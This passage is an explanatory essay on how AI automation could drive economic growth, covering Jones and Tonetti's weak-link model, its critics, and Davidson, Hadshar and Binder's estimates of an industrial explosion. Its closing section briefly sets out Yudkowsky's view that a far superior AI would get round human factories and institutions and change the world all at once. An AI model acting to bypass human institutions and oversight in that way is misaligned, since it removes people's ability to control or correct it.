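Jones and Tonetti use the model to estimate how much past growth came from automation. They look at total factor productivity, the part of growth that extra workers and equipment don't account for. In US private business, this productivity grew by 1.2% a year between 1950 and 2023.

No statistical agency records which tasks machines perform, so Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to estimate this, a measurement they call "heroic". The tool first listed 100 to 150 essential tasks for each sector that already existed in 1950 and that people could in principle do. It then estimated how far firms had automated each task at various dates. By this estimate, machines did a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023, taking over an average of about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year.

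When people do fewer tasks, each remaining task gets more labour. With σ at 0.3, this effect alone would have raised labour productivity by about 2.4% a year, and the measured increase was 2.3%. That leaves no growth to attribute to people getting better at the tasks themselves. This is plausible, because a graduate without a computer is probably not much quicker at inverting a matrix today than in 1950. Machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did. Multiplied by capital's 35% share of income, that difference accounts for essentially all the growth in productivity.

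Jones and Tonetti then ask what would have happened if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had not taken over any more tasks. At least 87% of productivity growth would have disappeared. The tasks machines already did would have become so cheap that almost no income went to machines, and slow improvement in the tasks people did would have limited overall growth.

Growth plausibly depended on machines taking over new tasks, but the 87% estimate of how much is uncertain. It falls to 57% if σ is 0.1 and rises to 134%, more than all the growth that took place, if σ is 0.5. If the true rate of automation was half of what the chatbot reported, the estimated lead of machines over people drops from 3.6 points to 0.1, and Jones and Tonetti give no figure for the lost growth in that case. A month before this draft, they had put automation's contribution at around half, according to the summary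 of their talk by Balsinde (2026), in *Past Automation and Future AI*.

The model also assumes that automation is smooth. A firm hands a task to a machine as soon as the machine costs no more than the worker, so the switch itself saves nothing. The gain comes over the following years as the machine improves. Jones and Tonetti acknowledge that productivity would jump if the machine were already much cheaper when the firm switched, but their simulations contain no such jumps. Automation by AI may not be so gradual. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, points out in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that AI already does transcription and routine translation for far less than people charge.

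### Two simulated futures

To look ahead, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. Research produces ideas that improve machines, and better machines take over more tasks, including research tasks. The extra output also pays for more research. This feedback loop speeds up growth, while the weak links hold it back.

In the first version of the model, AI continues the historical pattern, and machines keep improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Economic growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would be if growth had stayed constant. In the second version, the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, where machines improved 9.5 points a year faster than people. Growth passes 6% by 2030, approaches 10% by 2040 and keeps accelerating until income becomes infinite around 2060. Nothing in the model stops this acceleration,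 but in a real economy land and raw materials would run short before income became infinite.

Jones is still revising his projections. In slides from May 2026, he projects growth of 13% by 2040 in the fast version, which he calls "Moore's Law everywhere", while the slow version has barely changed. The fast version starts with growth of 4.2% in 2020. US output per hour was rising at about half that rate in 2026, so the economy was not following that path, at least not yet.

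The ending depends on the last few tasks:

- If 3% of tasks stay human for ever, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume that people improve. They chose that rate by judgement.
- If the human share keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, growth in the slow version climbs towards 19% a year over a very long time. In the fast version it explodes.
- If machines can eventually do everything, growth explodes in both versions.

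Growth therefore explodes only once the last weak links have gone or have shrunk so far that they hardly matter. In the slow version, the three paths are indistinguishable for about 75 years, so someone watching only the growth figures during that time could not tell whether the economy was heading for stagnation or an explosion.

### The abrupt end of a slow process

Jones tells audiences that growth could explode, "but slowly". The wait is slow, but the explosion itself isn't. An appendix by Jones and Tonetti contains a simplified equation for the computer-industry version, in which the growth rate rises with the size of the economy:

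growth rate = g × X^(Φ−1)

X is the size of the economy, which starts at 1. The initial growth rate, g, is 4.2%, and Φ measures the strength of the flywheel. If Φ is above 1, X becomes infinite after 1/((Φ−1)g) years. The estimate of Φ is 2.06, which gives between 22 and 23 years. Halfway through, growth has only doubled, to 8.4%, which is slower than China's growth in its fastest decades. It reaches 42% with a little over two years left.

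By Christiano's test this would be a slow takeoff, because output doubles over the four years from about year 15 to year 19, before the first one-year doubling starts in year 21. Yet less than eight years pass between the start of the four-year doubling and the explosion. Jones and Tonetti warn that the equation is only a rough guide to the full model, which takes about 40 years to explode. Even so, a planner could have decades of notice that growth was rising and still see most of the change arrive in the last few years.

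Something similar can happen within a single kind of work. In One Useful Thing's *The Shape of AI*, Ethan Mollick argues that progress looks sudden when a bottleneck is removed. He calls such a bottleneck a "reverse salient", a term from the historian Thomas Hughes, who noticed that a single unsolved problem often held up the development of a whole electrical system. Mollick's example is presentation slides. For more than a year, AI systems had been able to read a book and decide what belonged on each slide, but they had to build the slides with computer code, and the results were dull. In late 2025, Google released an image model good enough to draw a whole slide as a picture. AI systems could already do the rest, so good slides appeared almost at once.

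His other example shows how small the last obstacle can be. In two days, researchers used an AI system to reproduce and update twelve Cochrane reviews, which are exhaustive summaries of medical evidence. This would have taken people about twelve years of work. A person still had to be involved because the system couldn't email scientists to ask for unpublished data, though this caused less than 1% of the errors. An agent with an email account might remove that obstacle, and a benchmark that tested only reading and analysis wouldn't show that this was about to happen.

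Mollick makes Cowen's point that faster drug discovery only moves the delay to trials and approval, and he doesn't conclude that everything will suddenly advance together. He observes that each advance so far has left new gaps for people to fill, which is a fair description of the record up to December 2025, when he wrote. In the weak-link model, an economy in which machines do 90% of the tasks and are about to do the rest would have the same record.

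Workers could face a similar reversal. Jones recalls that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that medical schools should stop training radiologists. There are now more radiologists, and they earn more, because cheaper scan-reading makes their other tasks more valuable. Jones thinks that automating three-quarters of a job can raise its pay, while automating all of it, as may happen to Uber drivers, lowers the pay. If he is right, rising wages in an occupation are poor evidence that it is safe from full automation.

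### Whether people would keep the last tasks

Dominic Coey finds both camps reasonable on their own terms. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), Coey calls the weak-link model a sound way to measure past automation, but he sees nothing in it that is specific to AI. A growth economist would have recognised all its parts ten years ago. He lists five things that it leaves out:

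1. Firms would aim their research at the bottlenecks. In the model, new ideas improve machines across all tasks in a fixed pattern.
2. AI that improves AI has no place of its own, because the model has only one stock of ideas.
3. The link between research and new ideas comes from decades of older data, but AI may change it by helping scientists to find and combine earlier work.
4. Digital workers could multiply as companies invested in them, whereas human labour grows slowly.
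5. People and machines may do a hard task together. The model lets them replace each other but not cooperate on the same task.

The fourth point adds less than it seems to, because capital in the model can already multiply and take over tasks. The tasks it can't yet do hold the economy back, so calling some of the capital "digital workers" changes nothing unless they can do those tasks. The fifth point is more promising. If an AI adviser helped electricians or nurses to improve by 5% a year instead of 0.5%, their work would hold the economy back much less.

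Mollick gives an example of the first point: AI became good at mathematics quickly once the companies saw mathematics as an obstacle. But firms have always had good reasons to automate their most expensive tasks, and the historical rate of about 2% a year already reflects the resulting effort. A much faster rate would need some further cause.

The blog Bayesian Investor argues that recent AI systems differ from earlier machines, which did one job each, because they can carry what they learn from one task to another. The blogger thinks this began about a decade ago, too late to show up in data that end between 2017 and 2023. The blogger expects robots to do general physical labour about as well as people by around 2030, and growth of at least 30% by 2040. On this view, σ stops mattering once the remaining weak links no longer involve human labour, and the weak-link model itself would produce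 fast growth under these assumptions.

By the chatbot's figures, people now do about 19% of tasks. For that share to fall to 5% within ten years, machines would have to take over about 13% of the remaining tasks every year, nearly eight times the historical rate. With σ at 0.3, concentrating people on so few tasks would raise the productivity of labour by about 19% a year. Output could not grow that fast unless the stock of machines and buildings did too. At the investment rate that Jones and Tonetti assume, that stock initially grows by only about 3% a year, so a shortage of equipment would limit output long before a shortage of people did.

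Jones has answers to some of this. His fast simulation assumes a sharp break with the past, in which every industry matches the record of the fastest-improving one. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, he cites the long wait for self-driving cars. But the simulation is still based on how the computer industry behaved between 1987 and 2017, and an AI that could learn most jobs would be a different kind of break. Jones and Tonetti found that the rate of automation in the software industry had risen substantially even before language models.

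### One task in twenty

Binder accepts that some tasks may still need people for a long time but doubts that this would matter much. If people must still do one task in twenty, the workers freed from the other nineteen can move to it, and production could grow twentyfold before it needed more people. The top row of the earlier table shows this case, where tasks combine in fixed proportions and all the freed workers move to the remaining tasks. His argument therefore doesn't require that the economy can easily substitute other tasks for the scarce ones.

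It also doesn't contradict the weak-link model, in which people also move to the tasks that machines can't do. A ceiling can be finite and still be very high. Binder thinks a fully automated economy could roughly double every year. At that rate, an economy would grow twentyfold in a little over four years, and he expects someone to have automated the last tasks by then. That is a guess, but the incentive would be enormous, because the last human tasks would be holding back an economy many times larger than today's.

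The assumption that everybody moves to the remaining task is harder to accept. If that task is rewiring old houses, accountants would have to become electricians, and some would be too old or unwilling. If it is negotiating with foreign governments, adding negotiators may not produce proportionately more agreements. But firms can sometimes do without a difficult task. Binder notes that robots need hands mainly because people designed tools to be held, and a factory can fix the tool directly to the robot's arm. A list of tasks that were essential both in 1950 and today tends to miss those that firms dropped altogether.

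The last task left to humans may be checking the machines' work. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that even if AI does 99% of the work, the remaining 1%, essential human oversight, prevents an economic singularity, the point at which growth becomes infinite. By the formula for free tasks, with σ at 0.3, output could still rise sevenfold if nobody changed jobs, and about 700-fold if everyone became a competent checker. Oversight could therefore limit growth while still allowing the world to change greatly. A company in a hurry can also skip the checking, whereas it can't accept a building without wiring.

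### Models in which automation outruns the bottlenecks

Coey concedes that suggesting changes to a model is far easier than building a better one, and quotes the economists' saying that it takes a model to beat a model. By the middle of 2026, there were at least two candidates for a better model. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), which reviews this literature, contrasts Jones and Tonetti's results with one of them, by Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek.

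That model appears in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), where Davidson, Halperin and colleagues divide research into sectors that help one another. Better software speeds up research on chips, for example, and higher output pays for more research everywhere. But ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easier ones. Growth explodes if the two feedback loops together outweigh this. In a simulation based on trends in AI progress, they fully automated software research but only 5% of the tasks in other sectors, and the singularity came within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't change the result if automation advances fast enough.

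The conclusion depends mostly on the condition that automation advances fast enough. Davidson and colleagues show that bottlenecks alone are not enough to keep growth slow, and that anyone who relies on them must also claim that they will ease slowly. But Jones and his critics disagree about whether automation will advance fast enough, and a simulation that starts from trends in AI progress relies on the optimists' evidence.

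The other model, from three MIT economists, is set out in *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026). It assumes that machines learn a task from data, and that doing the task produces the data. When tasks are essential to one another, the economy must keep doing the weak links, those that machines do badly, and this generates the data from which machines learn to do them. In the paper's words, labour "trains its own replacement". Weak links therefore make complete automation more certain in the long run, and wages stop rising.

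The speed of change depends on whether the economy can build more capital. With a fixed amount, the human share of tasks falls quickly at first and then very slowly, following a power law. If the share is proportional to 1/t, for instance, it halves between years 1 and 2, again by year 4, and again by year 8. The decline slows because computing power is scarce and other tasks make better use of it, so people remain the cheaper choice for some work that machines could do. When Farboodi and colleagues let the economy in their model invest in more capital, growth explodes in finite time, even when tasks are strongly complementary and extra data bring steeply diminishing returns.

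Their model also allows for a middle period in which a few closely connected industries automate almost completely while most of the economy still runs on human labour. This can happen where data from one task help with others. National statistics would then look fairly ordinary and would be of little use in predicting how soon the remaining industries would follow.

### Total output and physical change

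Jones and Tonetti's forecast is about the value of everything that people pay for, including kindergartens, nursing care and professional sport. That value is a poor measure of how much the physical world changes. Suppose that automated factories made manufactured goods practically free, that these goods had accounted for a fifth of spending, and that σ was 0.5. By the formula, GDP would rise by only 25%, as it might in a good decade, even though the number of vehicles, drones and buildings might have multiplied many times.

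The total may also leave out better health. Conversable Economist suggests that AI-assisted research might give people alive today several more decades of healthy life, which could matter more to them than extra growth. Jones adds that weak links may even bring on some of the risks from AI sooner, because damage to one essential link can do great harm.

The slow-change assumption therefore depends a good deal on which tasks still need humans. A shortage of kindergarten teachers would hold down GDP without delaying any power stations, but a shortage of electricians would delay nearly everything people wanted to build. For this reason, Binder leaves babysitters, doctors and lawyers out of his calculation and counts only what mines, factories and building sites need to make more of themselves.

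## The view that physical growth starts slowly and then becomes very fast

Factories, mines and power stations multiply slowly today largely because people have to staff them. A country that doubled its factories in a year would not have the workers to run the new ones. As Binder points out, Americans therefore consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of what they invest only replaces things that have worn out. If machines could do all the work, including making more machines, a much larger share of output could go into new capacity, which would then add to output. People who expect this kind of growth accept that the physical buffer would last for the first few years, because the first robot factories would have to be built by an economy with hardly any robots. They think the buffer would then shrink with every doubling of capacity.

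### Why robots would come after software

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar set out this sequence in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they call a "rough research note". It was published by Forethought, a research group that studies the consequences of advanced AI. They expect AI to automate thinking before physical work, because companies have far more records of office work than of people handling objects, and because the tasks in AI research are less varied than those in factories and on building sites. They therefore expect an industrial explosion to start after an intelligence explosion.

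Physical growth would also be slower than AI progress at first. A company that has trained a capable AI can soon run millions of copies of it, but a company with a perfect humanoid robot design would need years to build a million robots. Robot technology improves more slowly too. The computing power that a dollar buys doubles about every two years, and AI algorithms become twice as efficient every year or less. Davidson and Hadshar guess that robots take between one and four years to become twice as efficient.

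### Workers directed by AI

The earliest gains would come from AI helping people work better. A builder or machinist could wear a phone, and an AI could follow the work through its camera and microphone and give advice as it happened. The AI could also plan the work across the whole site, so that nobody waited for a delivery or did a job twice. Since this needs no new machinery, it could start soon after AI became good enough.

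Davidson and Hadshar estimate that AI-directed human labour could raise physical output about tenfold:

- More productive workers would double output, since the best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average.
- Better-run organisations would triple it, since the top firms are about three times as productive as the average.
- Office workers who moved to manual jobs, once AI did their old ones, would double it again.

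Multiplied together, these come to twelve, which they round down.

The tripling looks much too high. The third part of Binder's essay series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) uses US government data showing that a plant near the top of its industry produces about 50% more from the same inputs than the average plant. Only about a third of the variation between plants reflects problems AI could plausibly fix, such as poor management, so the gain would be closer to a sixth. The best firms may also employ the best workers, in which case the first two factors partly count the same advantage twice.

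A tenfold rise in output would also take roughly ten times as much steel, cement and electricity. Good advice can cut waste, but that much growth would still require more power stations. Doubling physical output with the existing workforce would be extraordinary by historical standards, but it is more plausible than a tenfold rise.

### Robot factories and their learning curve

Growth could continue past that point once robots did the physical work too. A group of factories could reproduce itself even if no single robot or factory could do so alone. For example, one factory might make motors while another made the machine tools for the motor factory.

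Davidson and Hadshar estimate the initial doubling time in two ways. The value that US manufacturing adds in a year is about half the value of its buildings and machines, so it could reproduce them in about two years, or perhaps one if AI ran them better. Alternatively, a $100,000 robot that worked day and night, at twice the pace of an average worker, would do $240,000 worth of work a year and pay for itself in five months. But a fast-growing robot industry would have to build new factories instead of renting space in old ones, which raises this estimate to about a year.

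Their main text accordingly gives an initial doubling time of around a year, but the appendix ends with an estimate of "a few years". For comparison, the world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double, and solar panels, smartphones and electric cars each doubled about every two years for a time.

Later doublings would be faster if robots got cheaper to make. Costs usually fall as manufacturers learn from experience. Across the economy, cumulative production has to double about three times for the cost to halve, while computer chips have needed far fewer doublings. Davidson and Hadshar expect robots to need between one and five. If robots cost half as much to make, the same factories can make twice as many, and the doubling time halves.

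Suppose the doubling time starts at one year and halves in steps. The table shows when it would fall to an eighth of a year, or six and a half weeks.

| Doublings needed to halve the cost | Time until robots double every 6.5 weeks | Increase in robots by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.75 years | 8-fold |
| 3 | 5.25 years | 512-fold |
| 5 | 8.75 years | about 33,000-fold |

The doubling time would eventually stop shrinking, and Davidson and Hadshar use animals to estimate where. Rats can double their numbers in about six weeks in good conditions, and fruit flies can do so in days. Both have brains and can do fairly complicated things, so complex physical systems can evidently copy themselves that quickly. Davidson and Hadshar therefore take days or weeks as the shortest doubling time for robots. They also calculate that 5% of the Earth's sunlight could power about a hundred trillion humanoid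 robots, so a shortage of energy need not stop growth from becoming that fast.

The comparison with rats shows that the laws of physics allow complicated things to reproduce in weeks, but it doesn't show that an industry of mines, smelters and chip plants could. A robot factory has to start from ore, while a rat eats grain, which contains most of the molecules that a new rat needs. A plant has already built those molecules from air, water and soil.

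### What the input-output tables record

A firmer estimate comes from records of what American industries use in production. Every five years the US Census Bureau asks businesses what they buy and from whom, and the Bureau of Economic Analysis turns the answers into input-output tables. An entry might give the value of the electricity that goes into a dollar's worth of aluminium. Companion tables record the equipment and buildings that each industry holds.

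The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. According to Binder, he used it in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points. However, the economy still produced most things in much the same way in 1950 as in 1945.

The first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* applies the method to an economy without human workers. Binder takes the 2017 tables for 398 industries, assumes that machines do all the labour with no other change in technology, and calculates the von Neumann growth rate, the fastest rate at which the economy could grow if all its output went into making more of itself. The central equation is:

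(I − A − D)x = gBx

- x is a list of every industry's yearly output, in dollars.
- A gives the goods that each industry uses up, such as the dollars of steel in a dollar's worth of cars.
- D gives the goods that each industry needs every year to replace worn-out equipment and buildings, again per dollar of output.
- B gives the stock of equipment and buildings that each industry must have for every dollar of yearly output.
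- I is the identity matrix, which leaves x as it is.
- g is the growth rate, the same for every industry.

The left side is the amount of each good left from a year's production after subtracting what was used up as inputs and what replaced worn-out equipment and buildings. The right side is the amount of each good needed as new equipment and buildings for all the industries to grow at rate g. The two sides are equal only if the economy puts its whole surplus into expansion and produces each good in the amount that this expansion needs.

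With only one industry, the equation reduces to g = (1 − a − d)/b. Suppose a dollar of output uses 50 cents of inputs and 5 cents of replacements, and requires 75 cents' worth of machines and buildings. Then g is 0.45/0.75, or 0.6 a year. If the same plant ran longer hours and produced 40% more, each dollar of output would need only 54 cents' worth of plant and under 4 cents of replacements, and g would rise to about 0.87. These numbers are invented, but the results are close to Binder's, which are 0.61 if plants keep their present hours and 0.85 if they run around the clock, with stops for maintenance.

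With 398 industries, the proportions matter as well. Rearranging the equation gives:

(I − A − D)⁻¹Bx = (1/g)x

Multiplying a list of outputs by the matrix on the left usually changes the list's proportions. If it changes only the scale, the list is an eigenvector and the scale factor is its eigenvalue. By a standard theorem, the largest eigenvalue of a matrix like this one has an eigenvector in which every industry's output is positive, and no other eigenvector has that property. So g is 1 divided by the largest eigenvalue, and this eigenvector gives the mix of industries that can grow at that rate.

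At a growth rate of 0.85, the eigenvalue is about 1.2 years, the time the economy would need to produce a second set of all its machines and buildings if its output stayed constant. New machines start producing before the set is complete, so the doubling time is shorter, about ten months.

The mix of industries would be very different from today's. Machinery would rise from 1% of output to 17%, construction from 5% to nearly 20%, and basic metals from under 1% to about 7%.

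### Costs that slow the growth

Binder then adds the costs that the free-labour calculation leaves out.

| Costs included so far | Growth rate, plants running around the clock | Doubling time | Growth rate at present hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (free labour) | 0.85 | 0.8 years | 0.61 |
| Robots and computers | 0.79 | 0.9 years | 0.56 |
| Harder mining, dearer energy | 0.70 | 1.0 year | 0.51 |
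| Delays in building and delivery | 0.59 | 1.2 years | 0.45 |
| Consumption | 0.32 | 2.2 years | 0.23 |

These are continuous rates, so 0.59 means growth of about 80% in a year. With free labour, tables for other rich countries give broadly similar rates, from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France. This range leaves out Britain and Ireland, which Binder excludes because of problems with their data.

Binder assumes that a robot costs $30,000 and works nearly all the time, replacing about four full-time employees, so it would pay for itself in six weeks. Full-size humanoids cost far more at present, so he bases the price on the effect of mass production on car prices. If robots and the computers that run them both cost ten times as much as he assumes, the growth rate falls from 0.79 to 0.46, and the economy still doubles in a year and a half.

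Minerals slow growth even less. As miners turn to poorer ores, they might need two or three times as much equipment per tonne of copper or nickel, but metal mining is such a small part of the economy that this lowers the growth rate by only about 0.02.

Energy is a more serious constraint. Growing the economy fourfold would use up most of the remaining oil. Coal would last much longer, but burning it on that scale would be catastrophic for the climate. If the economy ran on nuclear power at the costs Binder expects for 2030, the rate would be 0.50 before any delays or consumption. Solar panels with four hours of battery storage would give 0.45, though that is too little storage to run a factory through the night. Both rates are well below the 0.70 in the table, which accounts only roughly for more expensive energy. For an economy that gave up fossil fuels, a doubling time of around two years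 is more realistic than one year.

Construction delays slow growth less than one might expect. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, though most factories take one to two years. Materials arrive throughout construction, so the average wait between their arrival and the building's completion is only about half the construction time. In Binder's central case, this wait averages six months for buildings, and the wait for equipment averages one month. Even if the wait for buildings were two years (about four years of construction), the economy could double in roughly a year and a half, before accounting for consumption.

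The largest reduction comes from people consuming some of the output themselves, a little under half of it in Binder's illustration. He thinks competition would push that share down, because after two years a country that reinvested everything would have about twice the production of an equally advanced rival that reinvested only half. Competing firms would have a similar reason to reinvest. But how much people choose to consume depends on politics as well as economics, and it can't be determined from the tables.

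### The first doubling

The rates in the table apply to an economy that already has the right mix of industries. The length of the physical buffer depends on how long it takes an economy with too many shops and offices and too few machine-tool factories to reach that mix.

A simple formula gives a first estimate. Suppose that investors put a share s of today's output into a fully automated sector every year, and that this sector also reinvests everything it makes and grows at rate g. If each dollar of yearly output requires κ dollars of capital, total output doubles after:

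T = (1/g) × ln(1 + gκ/s)

Binder takes 13% of US output as the upper limit for s because the country now invests roughly that share in buildings, equipment and housing. With g at 0.5 and κ at 3, gκ/s is 11.5. Adding 1 gives 12.5, which has a natural logarithm of about 2.5, and dividing that by g gives about five years.

The amount invested matters surprisingly little. If investors put in 1% of output, the formula gives ten years, and at 0.1% it gives under fifteen. Most of the automated sector's investment soon comes from its own output, so a smaller initial investment delays the growth but doesn't reduce its rate.

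The formula also shows why the buffer could mislead people. On the 13% path, the automated sector adds 6% to total output after one year, 15% after two and 55% after four. After ten years, the economy is nearly fourteen times its original size. Someone judging the new factories by their share of output in the second year might reasonably conclude that they were just another useful industry.

Binder's full model of the transition divides the US economy into 71 industries and calculates the fastest path to the new mix of industries without letting people's consumption fall below its present level. In the model, machinery and metals double within months because they start small. Energy takes the longest of the key industries to double because it is already large and power stations are expensive. Binder uses energy as his measure of the whole economy because every other industry needs it.

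The table shows how long energy output takes to double and to double again after full automation, with plants running around the clock.

| Conditions | First doubling | Second doubling complete |
|---|---|---|
| New plant works at once, consumption stays fixed | 2.4 years | 3.8 years |
| Half-year delay, at most 50% of output reinvested | 4.3 years | 6.6 years |
| Half-year delay, at most 30% reinvested | 5.3 years | 8.5 years |
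| One-year delay, at most 30% reinvested | 6.7 years | more than 10 years |

Energy output can't double within two years of full automation, even under the most favourable conditions. With realistic delays, the first doubling takes about four years and the next about half as long. Taking existing buildings and machines apart to reuse them would save a few months at most, because people are using most of them and much of the rest is housing, which is little use for building a steelworks.

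On these figures, full automation would still bring a slow takeoff by Christiano's test, because output would double over four years before it doubled in one. A buffer of four to seven years would be enough to retrain some workers or pass several laws, but it is much shorter than the life of a mortgage or a power station, and most of the growth would come after it ends.

### Methods suited to cheap labour

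The first doubling would also give firms time to change how they produce things. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder drops the assumption that firms keep using 2017 methods, which suit a world where labour is expensive and people have to be present. A mining company without employees needs no office block, canteen or payroll department. With delays estimated separately for each industry, removing such things raises the growth rate from 0.68 to 0.88.

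Old methods could also become useful again. American industry has spent seventy years replacing workers with machines, which made each worker more productive but meant that each tonne of steel required more equipment. If robots cost very little, a steelworks in the style of 1947, with many workers and modest machinery, would grow faster than a modern one. Binder calculates that the maximum growth rate of the US economy has more than halved since 1947. He estimates that an economy that combined old and new methods, ran plants better and built equipment that wears out sooner could grow at a rate of 1 to 2 a year (his central range), doubling every four to eight months.

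Each of these adjustments adds uncertainty. He is most confident about the offices and canteens, and less confident about how cheaply firms could build machines meant to last only a few years.

Delays also become more important as growth speeds up. Binder shows this with an economy that has a single industry. If it would grow at rate r with no delay, and new capital takes L years to start working, it actually grows at the rate g that satisfies:

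g = r × e^(−gL)

The learning curve brought the robots' doubling time down to six and a half weeks, but a construction delay of only three months would raise it to thirteen weeks. Past that point, cheaper robots help less and less, and engineers have to shorten construction itself. Concrete takes time to set, and a new chip plant needs months of adjustment before most of its chips work. Learning curves describe falling costs, so we can't use them to estimate how much faster such processes could go.

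Energy sets another limit, because a power source can't reproduce faster than it generates the energy used to make it. In the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder considers how short that period could become after decades of engineering. Today's solar panels take about a year to generate the energy used to make them, but a lot of their material is there to make them last twenty-five years. Binder's design lasts one year, uses thin layers of light-absorbing material and takes about ten days to generate the energy needed to make it, including its storage and 1,000 kilometres of power lines. When he also counts the factories that make the panels, he estimates that solar power could double in a little over two weeks.

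This is better evidence than the breeding rate of rats for a limit of weeks, but it applies only to energy. Binder leaves open whether the industries that make robots and chips could keep up.

### Chips as the slow step

If the calculation misses a bottleneck, it is most likely chips. Binder finds that data centres would make up only 0.5% of output in the fastest-growing economy, and electronics about 6%, so even expensive chips would not slow its growth much. But his capital data cover only about 70 broad industry groups, and he assigns each industry its group's average. He therefore treats a plant that makes the most advanced chips as needing as much capital per dollar of output as the average electronics factory. If such plants are much harder to expand than the average, his calculation would not account for it.

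The result also depends on how much computing it takes to replace a worker. Binder's central estimate is that one server, which costs $425,000 including its share of the data centre, can do the work of about 130 people. The plausible range spans four orders of magnitude, so the computing required could be a hundred times greater. One server would then replace 1.3 people, and at $70,000 a year per person it would take nearly five years to pay for itself. Binder's test with costs ten times higher doesn't cover this case.

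He replies that the cost of a given level of AI ability is falling quickly. That is true, and an AI that needed so much hardware would be too expensive to count as AGI as defined here. But the first AGI could be cheap enough to do a scientist's job and still much too expensive to do a bricklayer's.

A model by the economist Pascual Restrepo suggests that chip production could limit growth. In the model, AGI can do every task that growth depends on, given enough computing power. In the long run, the economy then grows only as fast as computing power does. If chip factories could double their output only every three years, the model implies that the economy would also double every three years. That would still be an industrial explosion, but considerably slower than Binder's.

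Firms would have ways around a chip shortage. A robot that stacks bricks might manage with older chips, which more factories can make, and the most advanced chips could go to research. Nobody has yet shown how much this would help.

### The queues of 2026

The AI industry is already running into limits of this kind. In November 2026 the International Energy Agency projected that the world's data centres would use about 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, roughly double the 2025 figure. It said that delays in connecting to the grid and shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment were holding growth back. Planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland would need far more power than the local grids can support.

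Data centres are better funded than almost any other kind of construction, yet on this projection their electricity use still takes about five years to double. In Binder's central case, the output of the whole energy industry doubles in four years. His robots would have to expand the energy supply for all customers somewhat faster than today's builders are projected to expand the electricity supply for data centres.

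His calculation mostly leaves out such waiting times. The lags in the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* include the time it takes to make a turbine or a transformer, but not the time a buyer waits in the queue. The paper's fastest case also assumes that AGI eliminates the time spent on permits and other paperwork, which is part of what delays a grid connection. It makes sense to ignore queues when estimating the long-run growth rate, since they disappear once suppliers have expanded. But queues could add substantially to the delay in the first few years, which matter most for the buffer.

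The memory chip market shows what the start of a build-out might be like. The market researcher IDC says AI orders and supply agreements now take about half of the available memory capacity. In early December, it forecast that the average smartphone would cost about 29% more in 2026. Binder predicts the same effect on a larger scale. Investors in robot factories would outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers, so physical goods would become more expensive before they became cheap, and more people might work in factories for a while.

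### Plans and real investors

The transition model also assumes a central planner who knows from the first day that full automation works and chooses the fastest path. The planner's exact goal matters less than it might seem because, according to a theorem about growth, the best long-term plan is to expand the machines that make machines first and switch to the final product near the end, whatever that product is.

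Real investors have to discover this path while competing with one another. A firm that makes transformers will build a second factory only if it expects the orders to last long enough to pay for it. Firms that remember earlier booms may wait, which delays everyone who needs a transformer. Other firms may build too much of the wrong thing. High prices correct such mistakes, but this takes years when each factory takes a year or two to build.

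The buffer could also be shorter than four years, because the model starts from the economy of 2017, which had almost no robots. If companies spend the years before AGI building robots, chip plants and power stations, as they have begun to do, part of the transition will already be complete when full automation arrives.

### The premise of full automation

All these figures count from the moment when machines can do everything that physical production requires. When Grilo (2026) reposted an interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, he commented that Binder's analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but give little evidence of how likely it is. His comment is fair, because the tables show what would follow from full automation but contain no evidence about whether it will happen.

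Binder argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also control a robot, which is a claim about how hard physical work is. His calculation starts from a point that Jones and Tonetti expect the economy to reach only after decades, if at all.

He treats slow adoption in a similar way. No one knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050, he says, so a few more years of diffusion hardly matter. This is reasonable for predicting when the world will change, but not for estimating the time between the arrival of AGI and the physical change. If the first doubling takes four years, another four years of hesitation would double the warning time.

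### Whether countries could refuse

Governments could block an industrial explosion, and they would have more opportunity to do so than with software, because steelworks and power lines need land and people can see them being built. Many countries already struggle to build them even when most citizens want them.

In Forethought's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, Binder argues that output could double about every year even under heavy regulation. His figures support this if regulation only slows construction, since growth would still be very fast with a delay of a year or two. They don't apply to a country that blocks construction entirely.

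He argues that competition would make it hard to refuse the robots. If one American state banned them, the factories would go to another, and if the United States banned them, China could gain a much larger industrial base. Even if both countries refused, they would have to stop every other country from importing the technology, and the temptation to import it would grow as one permissive country got richer. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* raises the possibility that authoritarian governments would have an advantage in adopting the technology, and could win the race to build an industry on AGI even if they lost the race to develop it.

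This makes permanent refusal by every country unlikely, but a delay is much easier. A robot economy needs chips, and if only a few countries can make the best ones, those countries could slow everyone else for some years. They would have to agree to do so early, when slow growth would give them little reason to. At first, a two-year head start would give a country less than twice its rival's production, because energy output takes more than two years to double. Once both countries were doubling production every year, the same head start would give it four times as much as its rival.

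## The view that a far superior intelligence could get round the slow steps

Companies would spend several years visibly building up to an industrial explosion. Eliezer Yudkowsky doesn't expect this stage. He thinks a sufficiently intelligent AI would not need human factories or have to keep to human timetables. In his debate with Christiano, he said he mainly expected the world economy to keep growing at about 5% a year until the world changed all at once.

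He accepts that institutions are slow. He thinks an AI that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day changes very little, because design is no longer the slow step. Each new AI would meet similar obstacles until one was capable enough to get round them. Until then, output would stay near its trend, with no sign of the coming change.

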